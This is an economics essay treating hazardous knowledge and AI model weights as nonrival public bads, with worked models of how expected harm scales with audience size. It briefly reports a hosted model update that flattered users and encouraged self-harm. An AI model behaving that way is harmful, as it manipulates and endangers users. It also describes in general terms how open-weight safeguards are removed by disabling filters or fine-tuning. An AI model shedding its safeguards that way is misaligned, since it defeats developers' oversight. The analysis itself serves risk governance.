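# Hazardous knowledge and capabilities as nonrival public bads

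## Rivalry, exclusion and what makes something a public bad

A thing is nonrival if one person's use leaves no less of it for others. Knowledge is the standard example, since any number of cooks can follow the same recipe on the same evening. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded from this that existing knowledge should be free of charge. But knowledge that is useful for doing harm, such as how to make a poison or where hospital software has a flaw, is just as nonrival as a recipe. So is a trained AI model that can help with such work. Economists define a public bad as a harm that falls on a whole group at once. Hazardous knowledge can cause public bads, and unlike smoke or noise, it costs almost nothing to copy and nobody can recall all the copies.

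The terms "rival" and "excludable" come from public finance, the branch of economics that studies what governments should pay for. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it, with a Bruckner symphony, which both can enjoy. A good is excludable if someone can in practice keep people from using it. A streetlight is non-excludable because whoever pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by its light.

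| | Rival | Nonrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema |
| **Non-excludable** | Common resource: fish in the open sea | Public good: a streetlight |

Goods can move between these cells. A cinema becomes rival when it fills up. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to the radio, but digital technology later let broadcasters shut listeners out. Cars are excludable partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. People usually exclude others from knowledge by keeping it secret. A formula in a safe is a club good that only a few people can use. Once somebody publishes it, it moves to the same cell as the streetlight, and it is very hard to make it excludable again.

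### Samuelson's condition

Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in his 1954 article "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". He defined a collective consumption good as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". The article contained no examples. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, suggests that critics prompted Samuelson to supply some a year later, with bread as a private good and an outdoor circus or national defence as public goods. In the 1955 version, which Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods* reproduces, the total amount of bread is the sum of what each person eats, while each person's amount of national defence equals the total.

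That definition did not involve exclusion. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Richard Musgrave with first defining public goods by both nonrivalry and nonexcludability, in 1969, and traces the four-cell table to a 1973 textbook. Samuelson's sums depend only on nonrivalry, so they apply to a secret formula as well as to a published one.

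How much of a public good should there be? A person buying bread compares what one more loaf is worth to her with its price. That comparison goes wrong for a streetlight, since one lamp serves the whole street. Samuelson's answer was to add up what one more unit is worth to each person and compare the sum with what the unit costs to supply. If MB is the marginal benefit to each of n people (the most that each would give up for one more unit) and MC is the marginal cost of supply, the best quantity is the one at which

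MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Another unit is worth its cost as long as the left side is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with only one unit to decide on. Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Neither would buy it alone, because the buyer would end up 50 worse off. Together they value it at 200, so it ought to exist, and if they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But each would do better still if the other paid for it all, so the station may never be built. Many economists see this free-rider problem as a reason to fund public goods through taxes.

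The same reasoning covers harms. James Buchanan, in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, allowed that people's "enjoyment" of such a good might be negative. A public bad, then, is a harm or risk that falls on everyone at once, one person's share of it not reducing another's. Here the sum runs over the marginal damage (MD) that one more unit does to each person, and the comparison is with the marginal cost of abatement (MAC), which is the cost of preventing that unit:

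MD₁ + MD₂ + … + MDₙ = MAC

Samuelson wrote about goods, and environmental economics uses a version for harms. *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation* (Freeman, 1984) derives a condition of this kind for polluting firms, under which each should cut its emissions until the last cut costs as much as the damage it prevents, summed over the population. Suppose a factory's smoke reaches all 10,000 people in a town, and one more tonne does each of them 2 dollars' worth of damage. The total damage is 20,000 dollars, so a filter that stops the tonne for 15,000 dollars is worth buying, though no resident would buy it alone.

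Reversing the signs works for totals like these, but not for every question. In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues found that standard ideas of fair division fail for public bads, which they think economists have neglected. With goods, one can ask whether a group would do better by taking its share and choosing separately. With a landfill or a motorway, a group that picks its own alternative harms people outside the group. Likewise, whoever publishes a dangerous method makes that decision for everyone it puts at risk.

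### Use and suffering

Calling dangerous knowledge a public bad can mean either of two things. It can mean that the knowledge is nonrival in use, so any number of attackers who have a method can apply it at once without getting in each other's way. It can also mean that the risk it creates is nonrival in suffering, so everyone faces the same threat and one person's exposure does not reduce anyone else's. All knowledge is nonrival in use, but whether the suffering is nonrival depends on what the method does.

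A method for making a disease agent that spreads from person to person would have both features. Any number of groups could follow it, and a single release by one of them could endanger a whole population. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, lists disease eradication and a low risk of world-scale war among the global public goods. The corresponding public bads are the danger of an engineered epidemic and the danger of such a war.

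A trick for opening and starting one model of car without its key is fully nonrival in use, since every thief in the country can learn and use it. But the loss from each theft is private, because it falls on one owner, and once a thief has driven the car away, no one else can steal it from that owner.

Any owner of that model could be the next victim, but the owners divide the risk among themselves. If thieves take 100 of these cars a year and there are 10,000 owners, each owner faces a 1 in 100 chance of theft. If the number of owners doubles and the number of thefts stays the same, the chance falls to 1 in 200. Adding people to a population does not lower each person's risk from an epidemic in this way. Precautions also differ, since an owner who fits a steering lock may send the thief to the next car, whereas someone who gets vaccinated tends to make the neighbours safer.

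The environmental economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates, whom Freeman quotes, described this contrast by calling a harm depletable if one person's absorbing it leaves less for others, and undepletable if it does not. Freeman's example of a depletable harm is acid deposition, because a pound of sulphur that lands on one farm cannot land on another. He argued that the best tax takes the same form in both cases. The polluter should pay the summed marginal damage, and efficiency requires no payment to the victims. That seems right, but the size of the sum can differ greatly. The factory's tonne of smoke did 20,000 dollars' worth of damage because it reached everyone. If it could land on only one resident's plot, and did 2 dollars' worth of damage there, a 15,000-dollar filter would be a waste of money. Dangerous knowledge also differs from smoke because the number of people able to cause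 the harm can grow with every copy.

Many real cases fall between the epidemic and the car. A method for cutting off a city's electricity threatens everyone in that city and perhaps nobody elsewhere, much as fire protection in Lower Manhattan does nothing for the Bronx. A public bad also doesn't have to hurt everyone equally. In an example from Buchanan's chapter, two households share a fire station, but the one nearer to it is better protected. Likewise, the frail and the robust face the same epidemic, but their damage terms differ in size.

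### Open-weight models, and what an attacker still needs

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* uses "open-weight" for models whose weights are freely available to download. Anyone can copy and run such a model, and the developer cannot recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several more restricted levels of access. A company may keep a model entirely to itself, offer it through an app, let outside programmers send it requests through code, or let them adapt it while it stays on the company's machines. A fully open model goes further than an open-weight one, because the developer also gives away the training data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*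 (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public.

Hosted access is on the near side of that boundary, because users send requests to the company's servers and get answers back without receiving the weights. The company can watch for abuse, tighten its filters, cut off a customer or shut the service down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

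Safeguards have the same problem. Users can easily switch off a filter supplied with an open-weight model. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose, to undo the caution its developer trained into it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one person needs to do this only once, because others can then download the altered copy. They describe open release as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release.

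In the table's terms, a hosted model is roughly a club good and an open-weight model is roughly a public one. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, similarly classify language models as nonrival goods that firms can make more or less excludable. But their claim that a model can serve millions of people at a marginal cost near zero conflates the model's weights with the computing capacity needed to run them. The weights are a file, which is nonrival, but running them is rival because a chip that is busy with one user's request has less capacity for anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between the idea of a steam engine, which everybody can share, and particular steam engines, which they cannot.

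Model weights differ from an idea on paper because they contain some of the capability itself. The reader of a document has to understand the instructions, fill in what the writer left out and do the work. If a paper describes a program, a capable model can write that program, then rewrite it when it fails on a machine the paper's writer never saw. Expert help used to be rival because an expert can advise only so many people in a day, but part of that help is now available in a file that anyone can copy. Experiments are needed to determine how large that part is.

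Dangerous capabilities are hard to remove from a trained model. Casper and colleagues report that models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, but the results are uneven. Filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk, while one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

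Even a very capable model can't supply everything an attacker needs. A rival complement is something an attacker needs besides the knowledge and that nobody can copy freely. A car thief needs little more than time and somewhere to take the car. Someone trying to make a disease agent needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill, and a model can only give advice about these. A supplier can refuse to ship equipment long after the instructions have become public, so it may still be possible to keep attackers from getting the complement when they already have the knowledge.

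Computing power is also a rival complement. A company that hosts a model provides the computing power and can monitor what users do with it. Users who run open-weight models themselves may go unmonitored, but they must find their own chips. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that the risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The barrier is lower for smaller models, which cost less to run.

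The usual economic advice is to let everyone have knowledge if it never runs out and costs nothing to pass on. That advice may not hold for some kinds of knowledge, because the same copy also serves every would-be attacker. Economic theory shows what determines whether it holds, and the evidence comes from natural experiments with published attack methods, case histories of secrecy and leaks, trials and expert forecasts of how much AI helps an attacker, and the record of AI models that developers have released or held back.

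## Theory: Arrow's case for free knowledge and the premise that fails

The advice to give knowledge away comes from Arrow's (1962) essay on how much an economy should spend on invention, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Arrow argued that competitive markets would produce too little new knowledge and not spread it widely enough. Dasgupta and David (1987), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, credit the essay with laying the foundations for the modern economics of research and development. Arrow mentioned at the start that private and social costs can diverge, but he did not discuss the use of knowledge to do harm.

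### The argument in four premises

Arrow observed that passing on a piece of information often costs very little. If it cost nothing, he wrote, the best allocation would require "unlimited distribution". Any price would then exclude people who would have gained from the information, without saving any resources.

Suppose a better way of drying timber is worth 10,000 dollars a year to one sawmill, 6,000 to a second and 1,000 to a third. If the inventor charges 5,000 dollars a year, the first two mills pay and the third goes without. The fees only move money from the mills to the inventor, but the third mill's 1,000 dollars of benefit is lost, even though letting that mill use the method would have cost nothing.

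Arrow concluded that any information, once somebody has obtained it, should be free apart from the cost of transmitting it. He knew that this would leave inventors unpaid, and he therefore wanted governments and other bodies that do not seek profit to finance research. Laid out in steps, his case for free distribution needs four premises:

1. Copying the knowledge costs almost nothing.
2. One person's use takes nothing from anyone else's.
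3. Nobody's use harms a third party.
4. Every user's gain counts towards welfare.

If all four premises hold, each new user adds to total welfare without subtracting from it, so welfare is highest when everyone who wants the knowledge has it. Arrow stated the first premise explicitly and covered the second by calling information an "indivisible commodity". He left the other two unstated, which is understandable in an essay about methods of production.

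Almost any invention hurts somebody, so the premise about third parties must be restricted to certain kinds of harm. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, separated an invention's technological effects, which are changes in what people can produce, from its pecuniary effects, which are changes in prices that shift wealth from one person to another. One of his examples was Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which had predictable consequences for the wool trade. When a wool merchant has to cut his prices, his customers gain what he loses. Arrow's argument fails when the harm is a loss with no matching gain to anyone else, such as a death or a wrecked machine.

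Premises 1 and 2 are as true of a method for making poison as of a method for drying timber. Knowledge of how to make poison is still nonrival, but the premise that using the knowledge harms nobody else fails.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, made nonrivalry central to the theory of economic growth. He treated technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials, which people can follow again and again once somebody has paid to work them out. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a disk drive. To double its output it needs a second factory and a second workforce, but it doesn't need a second design. If A is the design and X is the quantity of rival inputs, output F obeys

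F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

The same equation applies to a poison. A group that wants to make twice as much needs twice the equipment and staff but only one recipe, which other groups can use too. Romer contrasted designs with skills, such as the ability to add. A skill is tied to one person's body, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Practised skill is therefore a rival complement to the recipe, even when the recipe is public.

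### Whether the attacker's gain counts

If every user's gain counts towards welfare, so does a burglar's. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), accepted this. He treated crime, like pollution, as an activity that imposes costs on outsiders, and defined its net damage as the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, asked what evidence there was that society values an offender's satisfaction from murder, rape or arson. He allowed for exceptions, such as an arsonist whose fire warms the neighbouring houses, but thought them too rare and too small to matter.

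Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders’ Gains Be Counted?*, sets out both sides of the continuing argument. Lewin and Trumbull held that calling an act criminal already means judging it to have no social value. Friedman replied that economists who start by sorting people into deserving and undeserving assume the moral conclusions they meant to derive.

Whether attackers' gains count as part of welfare seldom affects whether sharing hazardous knowledge raises welfare. Let B be the gain to honest users, H the harm to victims and G the gain to attackers. Sharing raises welfare when B + G is greater than H if attackers' gains count, and when B is greater than H if they don't. The two tests disagree only when H is between B and B + G.

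Suppose that publishing a flaw in hospital software is worth $50,000 to the people who will repair it, but also lets an extortionist gain $5,000 while doing $200,000 in damage. Publication then causes a net loss of $145,000 if the extortionist's gain counts and $150,000 if it doesn't. Counting the gain would change whether publication is a net loss only if the damage were between $50,000 and $55,000. With an engineered epidemic, the attacker's gain is tiny compared with the victims' losses.

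Theft looks like an exception because the thief gains roughly what the owner loses. Becker recalled in his Nobel lecture that he had puzzled over why theft was socially harmful. He concluded that thieves use up time and equipment and risk prison. If theft is a competitive trade, people will enter it until these costs roughly equal the takings. Thieves as a group then keep little net gain, so the social loss is close to the value of what they steal. A newly published trick for opening cars might bring the first thieves a profit, but on Becker's reasoning others would soon join them until the profit was gone.

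Miceli, citing Polinsky and Shavell, reports the usual view among economists that leaving out offenders' gains mainly changes how much deterrence society wants. But he also raises a harder case, in which people disagree about whether an act is an offence at all. Following Ronald Coase, he points out that stopping one party from harming another harms the first. A method for getting round a government's internet filter is a hazard to the censor and a benefit to readers. The choice of whose gains to count therefore decides whether the method is judged harmful, before anyone adds up the harms and benefits.

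### Ownership, research and the flow of findings

Arrow gave several reasons why knowledge is hard to own. Any buyer can copy and resell it, using it in production reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they change firms. Legal rights only partly prevent this. He saw this as an advantage for spreading existing knowledge, since the best price for it is zero.

When the knowledge is hazardous, the same facts are harmful, because each is a way for the secret to get out. Patents don't help, since an inventor gets one by publishing the method, and having to pay royalties won't deter a poisoner. Charging a high price doesn't help much either. Arrow objected to prices because they turn users away, but the users they turn away are those with the least money, who need not be the most dangerous. For example, an extortionist might pay 50,000 dollars for the details of a software flaw,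 while a computer security student might pay only 50.

Arrow also expected private firms to do too little research, because research is risky, the inventor captures only part of its value, and the fee that pays the inventor keeps some users away. He showed that an inventor can never earn more than society gains. If a competitive industry makes 1,000 units a year at a cost of 10 dollars each, and an invention cuts that cost to 7 dollars, the inventor can charge a royalty of 3 dollars a unit. The price stays at 10 dollars, and the inventor earns 3,000 dollars a year, which is the whole social gain. If the saving is large enough to lower the price, the inventor earns less than the social gain because buyers keep part of it.

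That ceiling disappears when an invention can harm people outside the industry. If the same invention does $4,000 of harm a year to them, society is $1,000 worse off, but the inventor still earns $3,000.

In 2012 several research groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters expected the work to improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared an accident or deliberate misuse. People who decide on an activity without bearing its risks take more risk than is best for society, a standard result that Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) apply to such work in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*. They cite a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, which began with badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent.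 Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers faced higher prices.

Their remedy is to price the risk and add it to the cost of the research grant. Laboratories could buy compulsory liability insurance or pay a charge calculated by a public body. The charge would also suit deliberate misuse, where liability may be unclear afterwards. Arrow had warned that insurance, such as fire insurance, makes people less careful. Farquhar and colleagues see a related danger in any cap on liability, since a laboratory that pays nothing above the cap has less reason to avoid the worst accidents. No reinsurer could cover a global pandemic, so some cap seems unavoidable.

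Arrow's reasons for expecting too little research also apply to dangerous research. Somebody who finds out how a virus spreads collects only a small part of what a resulting vaccine is worth. This counteracts the incentive to do too much dangerous research when others bear the harm, so there could be too much or too little of it overall. An independent study for the US government quantified the risk of accidents in the influenza work but described the benefits only in words, so it doesn't show which effect was larger.

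Hirshleifer had already weakened the presumption that too little research gets done, without considering any harmful use. He imagined traders who all owned the same claims to next year's corn. If only one of them learned what the season would be like, his expected utility (a numerical measure of how well off he could expect to be) rose from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if he speculated. If everybody learned it, each stayed at 9.54. People may therefore spend resources learning things that are no use to them as a group. In his other illustration, a horse race costs 100 dollars to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth 5 dollars to society. Several owners, each convinced that his own horse will win, may still pay for the race together.

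He concluded that there was no general reason to expect underinvestment in research. The question is still open for financial markets. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe policy proposals ranging from subsidies for gathering information to taxes on speculative trading, and find that economists have largely left the welfare effects unexplored.

Speculation also gives people a motive to publish. Hirshleifer noted that a trader who has placed his bets wants everyone to hear the news, and he thought this socially useful because it makes information public. But someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a company's product can bet against its shares, announce the flaw, and make the same profit whether or not the company has had time to repair it.

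One of Arrow's claims does not reverse when knowledge is hazardous. He pointed out that information is both the product of research and its main raw material, so restricting its flow makes research less efficient. People who design vaccines and repair software also need to know about dangers, and secrecy slows them down, though only case histories can measure how much. But attackers build on earlier findings too. In Arrow's example, the discovery that one metal resists heat leads other inventors to test related metals. Similarly, news of a flaw in one program can lead people to look for similar flaws in others.

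### The buyer's paradox and the reviewer's

Arrow noticed that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. *Conditional Recall* (2025) attributes this problem to people's inability to forget at will, which means a buyer cannot inspect a secret and then give it back as he could a used car. Arrow thought buyers might rely on the average value of similar information in the past. *Conditional Recall* adds that owners of the most valuable information will then leave the market because an average price is too low for them, which lowers the average further.

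A person who must decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish is in a similar position. She cannot judge a method for making a virus more transmissible without reading it, and once she has read it, one more person knows how to do it. A second opinion would improve her decision, but it would also expose the method to another reader. She could judge by topic without reading the paper, much as Arrow's buyer goes by the average, but then she would block harmless papers on influenza and approve a dangerous one on a topic that sounds safe.

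A buyer who takes a secret without paying deprives the seller of a fee, whereas strangers may suffer if a reviewer passes on a dangerous method. Arrow thought the buyer's problem would vanish if the seller could keep legal rights over the use of the information. Those rights would not solve the reviewer's problem, because a poisoner would ignore them.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes a technical way around the buyer's paradox. It cites the case of John Harrison, who waited some forty years to be rewarded for inventing a chronometer that let sailors find their longitude. The buyer and seller would each appoint an AI agent, and the agents would examine the invention and bargain over it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes the last step, in which the environment responds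 to a deal by releasing the details of the invention and the commitment to pay in a single transaction, so that neither is released without the other.

A similar enclosure might help with hazards. An AI agent could read a manuscript inside it and release only a verdict, so human reviewers would not be exposed to the method. The author would still know the method, and the scheme would work only if the enclosure were secure and the agent's judgement sound. Mistakes would also matter more than they do in a sale, because nobody can take back a dangerous method that an agent has wrongly cleared for publication, while an agent that overpays for an invention loses its client money.

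### Free news that leaves everyone worse off

Arrow's conclusion can fail even when there is no attacker. Hirshleifer showed that free, accurate public news can make a whole community worse off by destroying its insurance. He gave no figures for this case, but a simple numerical example can illustrate it.

Ann and Ben each own a field. In a wet year Ann's field yields 100 bushels of corn and Ben's yields nothing, and in a dry year the yields are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Both dislike risk, so let each one's welfare be the square root of the bushels they end up with, which means each extra bushel adds less welfare than the one before. If they agree in advance to split the harvest equally, each is sure of 50 bushels and a welfare of √50, or about 7.07.

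Now suppose that a forecaster announces what the season will be before they have made their agreement. Whoever is about to have the good harvest no longer has any reason to share it. Looking ahead to the announcement, each farmer faces an even chance of 100 bushels and of none, and expected welfare is

½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5

The two fields still yield 100 bushels in total, but both farmers expect to be worse off. Each would give up as much as 25 bushels to keep the forecaster quiet, because √(50 − 25) is also 5. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that a community of people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the news before they had traded.

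In a wet year the announcement moves 50 bushels from Ben to Ann. Unlike the wool merchant's loss, this is more than a transfer, because Ben's welfare falls by 7.07 and Ann's rises by only 2.93. A person alone can always ignore news that is of no use to him. Ben can ignore the forecast too, but he can't make Ann ignore it.

Hirshleifer recognized limits to this result. If people have already agreed to share risk when the news comes out, the news doesn't destroy their insurance, and he thought this the more realistic assumption. News can also help people produce more. Suppose early warning lets the unlucky farmer save part of the crop. If it saves 10 bushels, the total harvest rises to 110, but expected welfare is still only about 6.6, and both farmers would rather not hear the forecast. If it saves 20 bushels, expected welfare is about 7.2 and the announcement does more good than harm. *The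 Two Faces of Information* includes both effects in a model of a whole economy and works out when the loss of insurance outweighs the help in adjusting to shocks, making even free and precise public information undesirable.

A free and accurate test for a hereditary disease could have this effect on health insurance if insurers saw the results before anyone bought cover. People can avoid this loss by buying cover before the results are known. But contracts with their neighbours can't protect them against a stranger who has learned to make a poison, so the harm from attackers is the more serious exception to Arrow's rule.

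### How far the reversal goes

Arrow could recommend wider distribution without examining any particular piece of knowledge because, on his premises, an extra user could never make things worse. If some users may harm third parties, such a recommendation requires comparing the benefits with the harms in each case.

Sharing can still be the better choice when the premise about third parties fails. If the repairs to the hospital software had been worth 500,000 dollars instead of 50,000, publishing the flaw would have been right despite the 200,000 dollars' worth of damage. The premise fails at least slightly for most useful knowledge. Road maps help burglars and chemistry textbooks help poisoners, but hardly anyone would withhold either. Farquhar and colleagues want researchers to pay for the risks they create, but they also think that avoiding all research with any theoretical risk would mean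 missing crucial opportunities.

A general presumption in favour of secrecy would require more than the fact that some users are dangerous. Harm would have to exceed benefit in most cases, which depends partly on how many people the knowledge reaches and who they are. It would also have to be hard for attackers to find the same knowledge elsewhere, and the benefits of secrecy would have to outweigh the damage that Arrow expected it to do to research.

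## Theory: how harm and benefit grow with the number of users

When some users can harm third parties, the number of users may matter, and a simple sum with hypothetical figures shows when it does.

Suppose M people receive an item, such as a manual or an AI model, that is worth b dollars to each of them. A share a of the recipients are attackers, and each attacker succeeds with probability p. Let b be $10, a be 1 in 100,000 and p be 1%. The chance that any given recipient is an attacker who succeeds is a × p, or 1 in 10 million. Attackers are so rare that including their own $10 barely changes the total benefit.

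### One victim for each attack

Suppose that each successful attack has a single victim, who loses L dollars. On average M recipients carry out a × M × p successful attacks, and the victims lose a × M × p × L in total. Dividing by M gives the harm per recipient:

a × p × L

Whether the benefit exceeds the harm does not depend on the number of recipients, because ten times as many recipients means ten times as many attacks and ten times as much benefit. If the item is a trick for stealing a $30,000 car, the harm is 0.3 cents per recipient and the benefit is $10, however many recipients there are. Car theft, the subject of one natural experiment, comes close to this pattern.

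Harm can still exceed benefit. If 1 recipient in 1,000 were a thief and half the thieves succeeded, the harm would be $15 per recipient, and sharing would be a mistake for an audience of any size. But if sharing is worthwhile with a small audience, it remains worthwhile with a larger one.

That holds even for a method of killing one person at a time. Gilson (2026), in an article about the economist Charles Jones, reports that the US government generally values a life at $10 million when it sets safety rules. At that value and with the original figures for a and p, the harm would be $1 per recipient, and sharing would still do more good than harm. Many people would refuse to weigh a stranger's life against small gains to others, but their objection would apply as much to a small audience as to a large one.

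### One success that harms everyone

Now suppose that the item is a method for making a disease agent, that all M members of a community receive it, and that a single success costs every one of them h dollars. Further successes add nothing. The chance that a given recipient does not carry out a successful attack is 1 − ap, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − ap) multiplied by itself M times. When ap is small, that is very close to e^(−aMp), where e is about 2.718. The expected harm per person is therefore

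h(1 − e^(−aMp))

With h at $1,000 and the other figures as before, the harm grows like this:

| People who receive the item | Expected number of attackers | Chance of at least one success | Harm per person | Benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1% | $1 | $10 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1% | $10 | $10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 9.5% | $95 | $10 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 63% | $632 | $10 |

As long as a success is unlikely, the harm per person is close to a × M × p × h. Sharing then pays only if M is below about

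b / (a × p × h)

which is 100,000 people here. A deadlier method lowers the limit. If an epidemic kills 1 person in 100 and a life is worth $10 million, h is $100,000, and sharing stops paying at about 1,000 people.

The car trick is as nonrival in use as the disease agent, but harm per person grows with the audience only for the disease agent, because each success harms everyone. So nonrival use can reverse Arrow's conclusion when the suffering is also nonrival, but not by itself.

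In the table, everyone at risk also receives the item. Suppose instead that 10,000 people receive it in a country of a million. Each recipient gains $10 and faces $1 of expected harm, so the recipients would vote to have it. Together they gain $100,000, while the country's million people face about $1 million of expected harm. Each new recipient adds about $100 of expected harm but gains only $10, so the expected harm from even the first copy exceeds its benefit.

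With 8 billion people at risk, the first recipient adds about $800,000 of expected harm. Later recipients add less, because a disaster that is already nearly certain can't become much more likely. Withholding the item therefore prevents the most harm at the start. Once about 113 million people have it, one more adds less than $10, and keeping it from everyone else prevents almost none of the expected harm.

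The formula assumes that a is the same for audiences of every size, so it may underestimate or overestimate how fast harm grows. If a publisher starts with people it has vetted, a starts low and rises as the audience widens, and harm grows faster than the formula predicts. If attackers are the most eager to get access, they will be among the early recipients, and later recipients will add little danger. The formula also leaves out what both attackers and the police learn from attackers' failures.

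*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies this kind of model to whole civilizations. Few people have so far been able to end ours, but biotechnology may give thousands or millions that power. Sotos found that a civilization's lifetime must be shorter than 1 divided by the product of two numbers, one for the lethality of its biotechnology and one for the psychology of its people. Similarly, if p is the chance of success per year, the average wait for a disaster is 1/(aMp) years, or ten years with a million recipients.

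Even with optimistic assumptions about psychology, Sotos put the median survival time of human civilization at decades to centuries. The estimate for biotechnology came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Writing a paper is a poor indicator of whether someone could make and release a weapon, so these survival times are much less reliable than the general relation between the number of capable people and how long civilization survives.

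### When users' discoveries help everyone

Some recipients will use the item to find things that help everybody, such as an antidote. Suppose each recipient adds, on average, g dollars to every person's welfare. The benefit per person is then b + gM, which also grows with M.

In the example, each extra recipient at first adds a × p × h, or a hundredth of a cent, to each person's expected harm. If g is larger than that, benefit exceeds harm for an audience of any size. For instance, g would be two hundredths of a cent if 1 recipient in a million made a discovery worth $200 to each person.

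If the discovery is worth only $50 to everybody, g is 0.005 cents, and the benefit of sharing exceeds the harm up to about 200,000 people, twice the earlier limit. Beyond that, the harm is greater. But harm per person can never exceed $1,000, while the benefit keeps growing, so the benefit exceeds the harm again above about 15.6 million people, where the chance of a disaster is 79%.

There are two good reasons to doubt that second crossing. Later users would often repeat what earlier ones had found, so discoveries would slow down. And if the disaster kills nearly everyone, the benefits of those discoveries end too, so having many people who could benefit does not make up for the danger.

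Other discoveries help by making attacks fail, which lowers p. If p falls in proportion to the rise in M, a × M × p stays the same and the size of the audience makes no difference. For example, if an audience of a million invents defences that cut p from 1% to 0.1%, the harm per person falls from $95 to about $10, the same as for an audience of 100,000 without those defences. If p falls faster than M rises, a larger audience is safer.

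Software is the most likely place for this to happen. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) reports an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and news of a flaw prompts programmers to repair it. Armies, by contrast, don't publish maps of their minefields, because outsiders can teach them little about where to put mines.

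The effect may also depend on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), as summarized in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, this tends to help attackers if the total is low and defenders if it is high. This could be because a brief search turns up flaws the defenders have missed, while an exhaustive search finds few that they haven't already repaired. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that the result assumes companies will invest in defence, and an attacker facing a company that spends nothing has the advantage at any level of spending.

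Biology looks less promising. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Defenders who rely on having better tools than attackers also lose that advantage if the field reaches a ceiling and everyone's tools are equally good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. It would therefore be risky to count on a large g or a falling p for biological methods.

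### Weakest links and best shots

How much a crowd of defenders can achieve depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer distinguished three possibilities in 1983, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer security. If two people make efforts x₁ and x₂, the protection they both get may depend on

- the sum, x₁ + x₂
- the weakest link, min(x₁, x₂)
- the best shot, max(x₁, x₂)

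Varian illustrates them with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total labour that went into it. If an enemy can climb over at the lowest point, only the lowest section counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters. The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) classes cuts in greenhouse gases as a sum and asteroid deflection as a best shot, since one successful interception protects everyone.

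When attackers act separately, the outcome depends on the best shot among them, because one success is enough to cause the disaster. Defense often depends on the weakest link. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (2010) notes that in computer security, power grids and oil pipelines, the failure of a single component may disable the whole network.

Having more people on each side then helps the attackers and hurts the defenders. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 on both sides. A randomly chosen attacker averages 50, the best of 9 averages 90, and the best of 99 averages 99. Among defenders, the weakest of 9 averages 10 and the weakest of 99 averages 1.

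Varian derived a similar result. As more people join, a system becomes more reliable if its reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, and less reliable if it depends on the lowest effort. In the second case, the person who finds effort most burdensome determines the reliability of the whole system, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome. If everyone is identical, adding people does not make the system less reliable, so the decline depends on differences between people as well as on their number.

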